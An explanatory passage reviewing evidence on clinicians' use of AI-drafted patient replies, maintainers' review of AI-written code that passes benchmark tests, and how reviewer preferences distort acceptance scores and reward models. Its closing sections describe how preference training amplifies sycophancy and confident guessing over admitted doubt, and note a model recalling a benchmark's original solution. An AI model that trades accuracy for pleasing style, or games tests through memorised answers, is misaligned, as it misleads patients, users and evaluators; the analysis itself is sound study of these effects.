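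Patients of many hospitals can write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure website linked to the electronic health record. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, began adding AI drafts of replies in 2023. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at a Dutch university hospital. A model sorted each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a draft using the prompt for that type, the message, and details from the record such as the patient's age, medications and appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and could start from the draft or from a blank reply, but couldn't send a draft without opening it first.

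The software logs this choice, and researchers usually report it as the rate at which clinicians "use" drafts. This rate doesn't measure acceptance, because a clinician can open a draft and then delete all of it. The log also doesn't record why the clinician made the choice.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They found that the professionals started their replies from the AI draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the hospital refined the prompts.

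The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% rate of draft use probably counts only answered messages, because 19.4% of all messages would mean that nearly every reply started from a draft.

According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, physicians leaned towards concise, neutral drafts, while support staff at the same health system, using the same software, were more receptive to a warmer tone. This is some of the best evidence from a live system that taste affects which drafts people use. It isn't conclusive, because the two groups may answer different kinds of message, and a tone that suits a question about an appointment may not suit one about a test result. Both groups also preferred drafts with more information, which isn't a matter of taste.

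Other American hospitals report similarly low use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% from three live systems. In the system with the 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of 30 primary care physicians, the software generated 66,200 drafts and showed the physicians 21,073 of them. The physicians used 2,264, or 11% of those they saw and 3% of the total.

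The Dutch figure of 58% looks much higher, but it includes replies that kept little of the draft's wording. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started 529 of them from the draft. They kept a meaningful part of the draft in 227 replies, or 25% of the total. In the other 302, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident when they wanted a blank page.

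The drafts did not save the Dutch clinicians time overall. Those who kept at least 10% of the draft took longer to start writing than those who chose a blank reply (a median of 53 seconds against 34), but spent less time writing (74 against 88). The total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In New York, replies took a median of 331 seconds when started from a draft and 355 when written from scratch. The messages were not randomly assigned, so the professionals may have used drafts for the easier ones.

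### What clinicians change

The idea that clinicians reject drafts for their tone comes in large part from the first trials. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, gave drafts to 52 physicians in San Diego in 2023. Some physicians disliked an "overly nice" tone, and one complained that the messages were "too nice and wordy, but sometimes offered good advice". Another liked the empathic tone because it made sending the message feel better. The physicians' replies became about 18% longer, and they spent about 22% more time reading before each reply.

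The pairs of drafts and sent replies that Tai-Seale and colleagues published don't fit the complaint that accurate answers are rejected for tone very well. In one, the physician kept the draft's pleasantries about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand but rewrote the part about a prescription. The draft had offered a 1.75 mg dose, and the physician raised a concern about side effects and explained that the dose couldn't be split. In another, the draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the friendly opening sentence and replaced the rest with an explanation that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow.

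In the Dutch example, the clinician even added warmth. A patient had asked when to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. According to the draft, the virus can stay in the stool for three weeks, so it would be best to wait until then. The clinician sympathised with the patient, advised waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery.

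The three pairs show that a clinician can complain about the tone of the drafts in general and still spend most of the editing time on substance. They are too few to establish what clinicians usually do, and researchers may pick examples because they are instructive.

One San Diego physician used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because replies to less familiar patients needed less personal detail. This fits the earlier suggestion that clinicians protect their own voice with patients who know them, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a physician who knows a patient has more facts to add.

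### Measuring the editing load

Counting changed words gives a swapped synonym the same weight as a changed dose. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared meanings instead in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a study from Dartmouth College. They had a model draft a reply to a patient's message that a clinician had already answered, then estimated how much editing would turn the draft into the clinician's reply. They did not observe clinicians editing the drafts.

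A second model, which acts as a judge, takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. If it finds some, that is a match. If not, the clinician would have to add the sentence. Any sentences left over in the draft are ones the clinician would have to delete. The score combines the three counts:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

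Suppose the clinician's reply has four sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match sentences in the reply. That gives two matches, two additions and six deletions, so the score is 4 / 12, or 0.33. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 33% reduction in the clinician's editing.

Matches depend on meaning, so "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms" counts as a match for "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous". The measure therefore leaves out most of the rewording that translation researchers would call preferential and captures disagreement about what a reply should contain.

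The score probably overstates how much clinicians would edit, because it assumes that they would keep going until the draft matched the reply they would have written on their own. A clinician might just send an adequate draft. The score also treats deleting a sentence as equal to writing one, although deleting is much quicker.

The second, looser measure compares themes. Seegmiller and colleagues worked with primary care clinicians to identify eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, medical assessment and treatment planning. A draft gets credit for a theme that also appears in the clinician's reply, even if the content differs.

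By this measure, drafts from models without special training or prompts rarely included questions and offered assessments and treatment far too readily. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The draft advised her about diet while she adjusted to the drug, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant, which is clearly a change in substance.

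The severity of the shortage of questions depends on which set of clinician replies serves as the standard. The study used three sets. The first contained replies that clinicians had sent to patients in their ordinary work. For the other two, paid clinicians wrote ideal replies as if they had unlimited time, on a form with a separate box for each theme. One set answered real messages and the other partly synthetic ones.

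| Share of replies containing | Sent to patients | Ideal, real messages | Ideal, partly synthetic messages | Unadapted AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81% | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 5% | 23% | 79% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 2% | 9% | 79% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 27% | 24% | 5% | 82% |

Clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they actually sent, not much more than the 2% of AI drafts that included such questions. The large gap is between the drafts and the ideal replies, and the form for the ideal replies had a box for questions about symptoms, which encourages clinicians to include them. The drafts' surplus of assessments and treatment plans is more convincing, because it appears in comparisons with all three sets. The figures for the drafts are averages over three small models,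 so a leading model might do better.

### Adapting drafts to individual clinicians

The best drafts scored about 0.25, which suggests that they would save a quarter of the editing. Colleagues' replies scored about the same. When three clinicians answered the same 40 messages and the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 0.24. One clinician expressed sympathy to a patient whose allergy medicine wasn't working and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped. Another answered the same message with six questions, including ones about fever and shortness of breath, and told the patient to make an appointment.

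Some of these differences reflect considered views: several clinicians told the researchers that a backup plan ("if you feel dizzy, call us") burdens patients more than it helps them. A clinician who deletes the plan from a correct draft is making a judgement about the patient, not just expressing a taste. A colleague might judge differently, and the deletion doesn't show that the draft was wrong.

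Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians. Their experiments don't test this, because no model learned from one clinician's past replies and then drafted for that clinician. Dartmouth's own account attributes a 33% gain in accuracy and a 26% cut in editing to individual adaptation, but the 33% gain came from adapting models to the eight themes. The 26% is the estimated saving with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted with an explanation of the themes.

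Adapting models to the themes had mixed results. The prompt raised Gemini's score from 0.23 to 0.26 but lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.22. The researchers also trained small models on pairs of replies, one enriched with a theme and the other stripped of it. This made the models much better at including questions about symptoms where the ideal replies did. But when compared with the replies clinicians had sent, these models scored 0.14, while unadapted models scored 0.10 and models trained only on past replies scored 0.15.

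The case for adapting a model to each clinician therefore depends on how much clinicians differ. If a colleague's reply saves only 24% of the editing, a model that writes like an average clinician probably won't save much more. A model that learned one doctor's habits might, but it would also learn the bad ones.

### Blinded ratings

When people compare replies from AI and clinicians without knowing which is which, they often rate the AI's as more empathetic. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Five of the six that directly compared AI and physician replies found the AI's significantly more empathetic. Pooling four studies gave a large difference of 1.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.44 to 1.60. None of the ten was a randomised trial,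 and the models are now old.

Clinicians rate the drafts well too. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues asked 16 primary care physicians in New York to judge AI drafts and replies by healthcare professionals. The physicians rated the AI drafts higher for communication style and empathy and similar for overall quality, although the drafts were longer and harder to read. These physicians came from the health system where professionals used about a fifth of the drafts.

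In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 Swedish mental health clinicians rate answers by GPT-4 and by experts to letters in a newspaper advice column. GPT-4's answers averaged 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.05 for the experts' answers. For scientific quality, the averages were 3.46 and 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians couldn't tell which answers GPT-4 had written, but they strongly preferred those they believed were by an expert. Since they guessed the author after reading, they may have credited the experts with the answers they liked.

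In one comparison in Hu and colleagues' review, dermatologists and people without medical training both preferred the physicians' replies to those of GPT-3.5. The physicians' replies also scored higher for empathy and accuracy.

Blinded raters thought that drafts from newer models needed much less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six Mayo Clinic clinicians rate draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Epic's built-in tool wrote one set of drafts. The clinic's own system produced two more sets by searching the full record for relevant facts and then having GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reply. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the clinic's drafts needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

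The result suggests that missing information causes much of the editing, because access to more of the record would make little difference if clinicians edited mainly for taste. The drafts differed most in completeness, which supports this explanation, and in empathy, which doesn't. The systems also used different models and prompts, so the study can't separate the effects of missing information and taste. The researchers also left out messages that depended on images or earlier conversations that the models couldn't see.

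The six clinicians agreed more about empathy (a weighted kappa of 0.61) than about correctness (0.25), while the Dutch panel of cancer specialists agreed more about correctness than empathy when judging lifestyle advice. One possible reason is that the AI drafts varied less in correctness than in empathy, and less variation tends to lower kappa.

### Why outside raters like wording that the signing clinician changes

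Blinded raters and the clinicians who sign the replies judge different things, so a draft can get top marks for empathy and still need a different dose. The San Diego examples suggest that some physicians correct the dose and keep the sympathetic opening, in which case the two judgements don't conflict.

The standard of comparison also differs. Most blinded studies compare the AI's reply with one that a busy clinician wrote, perhaps in a minute between appointments. A clinician reviewing a draft compares it with the reply they would otherwise write, to a patient they may have known for years, so they can easily reject a draft that raters in a blinded study would prefer.

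Raters also often know less about the patient than the clinician does. The clinician may remember that this patient panics at the word "tumour" or has already tried the remedy in the draft. The Mayo raters could consult the record, but they hadn't met the patients.

Length affects patients and physicians differently. A patient reads one long, reassuring reply and may be glad of it, while a physician has to check every sentence of dozens of them. In one study in Hu and colleagues' review, laypeople were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies, but their satisfaction didn't necessarily match clinicians' ratings of quality and empathy. A physician who cuts reassuring sentences from a correct draft may therefore remove something the patient would have valued. The clinician who signs the reply is also accountable for it, unlike a rater.

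None of these studies had the same clinicians rate drafts blind and later decide whether to send them, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes. Even the New York comparison is between 16 physicians who gave ratings and 75 professionals who answered messages.

### Reasons for leaving a draft unused

The rate at which clinicians use AI drafts doesn't show whether a discarded draft was correct and adequate, or why the clinician discarded it, so it can't prove that clinicians reject drafts out of preference.

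Often no draft was needed. The New York software drafted replies even to messages like "Thanks, see you Tuesday," where the patient doesn't expect an answer. If researchers count these drafts as unused, the use rate falls even though nobody rejected them.

Other drafts leave out what the patient asked for. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) had two primary care physicians examine 201 drafts that an older Epic tool, based on GPT-3.5, had written for colleagues. The physicians faulted 56 of the drafts for general messages for how they conveyed information. Of these, 34 didn't address what the patient needed to know, 21 were wrong about how the clinic worked and 11 were wrong in some other way. Only one was unprofessional in its delivery. Some drafts had more than one fault. The physicians saw no medical records, so they may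 have missed errors that a treating clinician would catch.

In the same study, the physicians found inappropriate, inadequate or missing attempts to build rapport in 17% of all 201 drafts, and good ones in 43%. They also said whether they would use each draft themselves, and the researchers deliberately left disagreements on this unresolved, as a matter of individual preference. But the physicians identified the rapport problems as faults in the drafts, not as reasons for discarding them. A clinician who discarded a draft with a clumsy greeting and a missing answer might have done so because of only one of those faults.

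Drafts at the Dutch hospital left out information partly because the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, in order to comply with European rules on medical devices. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a tablet, a clinician has good reason to discard a draft that doesn't answer the question, even if it is polite and accurate. All specialties also shared the same prompts, which may help explain why neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and gastroenterologists only 30%.

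Clinicians also reject drafts because they find them inconvenient to use. Four of the six clinicians in the pilot that preceded Lee and colleagues' study stayed to the end, and all four voted against adopting the tool. They said that existing features of the record software could do a similar job, and that reviewing and editing drafts added to their mental effort. A clinician who thinks this way may skip a good draft without reading it.

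The remaining explanation is taste. Some clinicians probably discard adequate drafts because of tone, given the San Diego comments and the different preferences of New York's physicians and support staff. In another trial in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians named tone as a barrier, along with relevance and accuracy. No deployment both recorded why each draft was discarded and had someone else check whether it was correct, so the share of discards due to taste is unknown. The increase in use after New York changed its prompts doesn't reveal that share, because a new prompt can change both content and tone.

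### Errors that clinicians leave in

Clinicians also send drafts they should have corrected. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five physicians caught it. At least 65% missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

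Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. Some of them may have improved the wording of a reply that could have harmed the patient. An edit therefore doesn't show that the clinician checked the facts.

Some physicians might also have missed the signs when writing without a draft, but the researchers suspect that physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better drafts could make the remaining errors harder to catch, much as translation students missed more errors in the more idiomatic French. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, a 2024 study found that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing but that 7% would have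 been unsafe. If clinicians start editing less, a hospital can't tell from that alone whether the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped checking them.

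## Programmers who review AI code that passes its tests

Correctness is quicker to check in code than in the AI drafts that clinicians discard, because software projects usually have automated tests. These are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the shoe shop's website has a function that calculates the last day a customer can return an order. A test might enter a delivery date of 1 March and check that the function gives 31 March. Whether the function passes doesn't depend on whether the reviewer likes how it is written.

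But tests only cover the cases somebody thought of. A function that also gave customers 30 days to return sale goods, which have a 14-day limit, would pass this test. So a reviewer who rejects code that passed its tests may dislike the style, but may also have found a bug the tests missed or expect the code to be hard to change later.

### How SWE-bench Verified tests code

Programmers propose changes to an open-source project by submitting a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, then merges the change into the project or asks for revisions.

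SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks taken from the histories of such projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model gets a description of a real problem and the project's code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some of the tests come from the pull request that solved the problem, and the old code fails them. The old code passes the others, which check whether the fix has broken something else. A fix counts only if it passes both sets.

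### Maintainers' decisions on AI-written changes

In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge code that passes these tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to projects they work on. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both are now well behind the best models, so the acceptance rates are out of date.

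The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. They were to judge as they usually would, except that they couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They also ignored whether a change came with new tests of its own, because METR hadn't prompted the models to write proper ones. They accepted each change or requested revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated the change's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

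METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the models' test scores, or 24.2 points below after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human-written code. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

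The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap may reflect that person's standards or the project's. METR also found that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores from older to newer models, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included.

The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor can usually revise code after a maintainer comments on it. A rejection in this study therefore means that the maintainer wanted something changed before accepting the code, which might have taken minutes or days.

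### Reasons for rejection

The review form offered three main reasons for a rejection: the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. If the maintainers were right about those errors, the tests had missed faulty code and the rejections were correct.

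The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. On many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one's only recorded problem was code quality, so most of its improvement did not show in the acceptance rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

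Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the software company Azul, argued in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that the quality rejections probably reflect the maintainers' subjectivity, because good style is a matter of opinion. Subjectivity can't explain all of them, because the category includes breaches of a project's standards, many of which a contributor can look up. The form had no separate box for taste, so the study doesn't show how many of the quality rejections were due to it.

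### Merged human code that the maintainers rejected

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that passed the tests and that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They accepted 32 of the 47, or about 68%.

On average, the maintainers rated the 47 changes about 90% of the way to mergeable. They gave about 40 of them 80% or more, so at least eight of the 15 rejected changes must have been in that group. METR concludes that maintainers' subjective standards play a part in whether a nearly ready change is merged. But about seven changes got less than 80%, so the maintainers sometimes saw larger problems in code that their own project had accepted.

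METR allows for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%, meaning its changes were accepted half as often as the human ones. The adjusted rate is the true share of mergeable changes only if all 47 human changes deserved to pass and the maintainers were equally strict with good AI code. A full correction would also need to account for bad changes that the maintainers accepted.

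The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for merged human code could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. At those two extremes, the average gap would be about 16 or 29 points, respectively, instead of 24. The maintainers' strictness therefore explains part of the raw gap of 35 points, but probably not most of it.

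It is tempting to treat the 32% as the rate at which programmers reject good code for reasons of taste. It is real evidence of subjectivity, because another review had already approved each of these changes. But other things could have affected the rate:

- The problems were old. A change that followed a project's rules when it was merged may break the current ones, and rejecting it for that isn't taste.
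- The maintainers had no automated checks. Some may have rejected a change because they couldn't confirm that it worked.
- They may have recognised some of the human changes from the project's history, which would have made them more likely to accept.
- They may have suspected that a human change was AI-written and judged it more harshly, as readers of medical advice did when they saw an AI label.

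These influences push in different directions, so the rate for taste alone could be higher or lower than 32%. METR found no sign that seeing the same problem several times with different solutions made the maintainers stricter or more lenient.

A better measure would be how often two maintainers of one project disagree about the same change. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but divided the changes between them at random, so this can't be measured from its study. Having both review the same recent pull requests, with the automated checks running, would remove most of the problems above.

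### Taste and future maintenance

Whether an objection to wording is about substance depends on what the wording would change for the intended reader. Code is written for programmers as well as computers. Two versions of a function can behave identically when run, but a programmer who has to fix the function in three years may understand one and misread the other. So more style choices count as substance in code than in a reply about shoes.

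An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), checked AI-written changes for faults that would stop a merge even if the code worked, such as missing documentation and bad formatting. If a project has written rules on these, the objection is about substance, although a formatting fault may take seconds to fix. The study also checked for code that was verbose, brittle or hard to read, and those words cover both real problems and matters of taste. Using 400 lines where 150 would do gives the next programmer far more to read and more places to make a mistake, but using ten lines where the maintainer would have used eight will probably never affect anyone.

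*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints a program's warnings, and to use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of these and sent the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. The user would see exactly the same text as if the model had used the function throughout, but this solution fails outright under the grading criteria.

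The objection is that somebody may later change where LOG_WARNING sends its text. If they redirected it to a log file, for example, the first line of a warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. This objection is about substance because it concerns a specific effect. The model had also arguably not followed the instruction to use the function for every warning.

The maintainer is still predicting that someone will redirect the warnings. If nobody ever does, the contributor loses some time and the rejection prevents nothing. The maintainer can check the project's history to see how often people have made this kind of change, just as the shop can check its call records to see whether curt replies lead to phone calls. A maintainer who prefers one clear variable name to another has no such record to check.

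### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests can also reject correct code because of the wording of a message. In one scikit-learn task from the original SWE-bench, users could set an option that the program then ignored. The test required any solution to display a specific two-sentence warning about the option, word for word. The problem description didn't mention a warning, and the programmers had agreed on the text in a discussion the model couldn't see.

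OpenAI had three software developers screen each of 1,699 tasks from the original set. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one of the three saw a serious problem with tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified from the tasks that passed this screening and a similar check for vague descriptions.

Some over-strict tests made it into SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that enforced details a correct solution didn't need, and another 18.8% had tests for features the description never mentioned. One test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a working solution that used any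 other name would fail.

OpenAI looked only at 138 tasks that were hard for o3. Unfair tests make tasks harder, so the 35.5% doesn't apply to the full set of 500. The 35.5% is 49 tasks, or about 10% of the 500. OpenAI found serious flaws of some kind in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

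METR found even less evidence of the problem. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and would have merged a failing change for only one task. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, and a maintainer may refuse to merge working code because of its quality, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

Strict tests also reward models for remembering the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one task required an option called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its reasoning that the real project had added an option by that name.

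OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. Others are too strict, because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every possible solution. So although test results don't depend on the reviewer's taste, they can depend on the original programmer's choices, including names and phrasing.

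### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to measure code quality as well as correctness without rejecting code for trivial differences. Experienced maintainers write the tasks for their own projects and spend more than 40 hours on each. They divide the grading criteria into blockers, which code must meet to be merged, and non-blockers such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

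Each author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid. If a test depends on a detail such as a function's name, a language model can adapt the test to fit the solution. A language model also judges whether the code meets the quality criteria, so the scores may reflect some of the biases of LLM judges.

This design makes maintainers commit to their standards before they see a model's code, so they can't invent an objection because a particular solution annoys them. They can still write a personal taste into the criteria, and the check for rigidity won't reveal it if the author's own alternative solution follows the same habits.

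Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug that also exists in related code, the model should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*.

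Solutions that clear every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the model's solutions cleared them, and probably more. It doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's changes. The solutions that didn't clear every blocker may have had a bug or a design that the maintainer wouldn't accept, and the overall score doesn't separate the two. A score of 100% isn't a realistic standard for people either, given how METR's maintainers treated merged human code.

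Cognition's checks on its own tasks also suggest that some of that human code deserved to be rejected. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the standard solution differs from the one the project had merged. Reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability. Some of the 15 changes that METR's maintainers rejected may also have had faults that the first reviewer missed, though Cognition checked different changes.

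## How these rejections distort scores, rankings and training

Companies usually add up verdicts to compare systems, or use them to train the next model. When an employee rejects an answer and spends a minute rewriting it, that rejection can then affect which system a shop buys and how the next model writes.

### Acceptance rates

Let p be the share of a system's answers that are correct, a the share of its correct answers that reviewers accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Then:

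acceptance rate = pa + (1 − p)b

The first term represents the correct answers that reviewers accept, and the second represents the wrong answers they accept. If reviewers never made mistakes, a would be 1, b would be 0, and the acceptance rate would equal the accuracy.

Suppose the shoe shop tries two systems on 1,000 customer questions each. System A's replies are blunt, and 90% are correct, while system B's are friendly, and 80% are correct. Employees accept 30% of the wrong replies from each system, but they accept 90% of B's correct replies and only 70% of A's.

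| | System A (blunt) | System B (friendly) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted | 630 | 720 |
| Correct replies rejected | 270 | 80 |
| Wrong replies accepted | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong replies rejected | 70 | 140 |
| Acceptance rate | 66% | 78% |

B scores 12 points higher although it makes twice as many mistakes. If the shop sends every reply its employees accept, choosing B doubles the number of wrong replies that reach customers.

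A manager who reads A's 34% rejection rate as an error rate might spend a month checking the returns database and adding policy documents to the prompt. Even if this eliminated every mistake, the acceptance rate would rise only from 66% to 70%, because employees would still reject 30% of the correct replies. Softening the tone until they accepted 90% of the correct replies would raise the rate to 84% without fixing a single mistake. A team whose target is the acceptance rate will soon notice that softening the tone raises it more than fixing mistakes does.

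False rejections don't reverse a ranking if they fall equally on both systems. If employees accepted 70% of the correct replies from each, A would score 66% and B 62%. The order would be right, but the 10-point gap in accuracy would shrink to 4 points, so the shop would need a larger sample to detect it. The order reverses only when reviewers reject one system's correct answers more often than the other's. Here, A's score would fall to B's if employees accepted only about 83% of A's correct replies.

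The score also rises when reviewers miss errors. If B's friendly tone made employees less suspicious, so that they accepted 40% of its wrong replies, its acceptance rate would rise to 80%. Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for p, but a log of acceptances and rejections doesn't contain either value.

OpenAI's GDPval ranking, described earlier, may be a real case of a more accurate system placing lower because of its presentation, although the graders had good reason to mark GPT-5 down for its formatting.

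### How a style preference enters the reward

When developers train a model on people's choices, they usually start by training a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score called a reward. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

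An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards. With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment follow the same curve on a different scale.

During training, the developer adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy, like a greeting, affects the reward only if it affected those choices.

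Suppose the shop's employees compare pairs of correct replies and prefer the one with a greeting 70% of the time. To match this, a greeting has to add ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to the reward. Suppose many employees also overlook a wrong deadline, so they prefer a correct reply to a wrong one in the same style only 65% of the time. Being correct then adds about 0.62. If the two effects add up, the rewards are as follows, with the plain correct reply set to zero.

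| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with greeting | 0.85 |
| Wrong, with greeting | 0.23 |
| Correct, no greeting | 0 |
| Wrong, no greeting | −0.62 |

The wrong reply with a greeting gets a higher reward than "You have 30 days from delivery", and the formula predicts it would win 56% of the time.

A reply that is both correct and friendly gets the highest reward, so training doesn't push a model that can write one toward wrong answers. Rewarding a style reduces accuracy only when the two conflict, for example when the model doesn't know the answer and a confident guess gets a higher reward than an admission of doubt.

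Training then makes the favoured style more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to:

original chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose the original model puts a greeting in 20% of its replies, and a greeting adds 0.85 to the reward. The share of replies with a greeting rises to 37% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 3. It approaches 100% as β grows, even though employees preferred the reply without a greeting 30% of the time.

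Under the same formula, a modest reward for a mistake that the original model almost never makes leaves that mistake rare, because the reward only multiplies its original probability. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the original model assigns a high probability to the right answer whatever the user believes. The risk is therefore greatest on questions that the model already sometimes gets wrong.

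### Firm rewards where reviewers are divided

The Bradley-Terry formula can represent a divided panel. If two of three annotators choose answer A, scoring A 0.69 higher than the other answer gives it a two-in-three chance of winning. But developers often keep only the majority verdict, which records a 2–1 split simply as a win for A.

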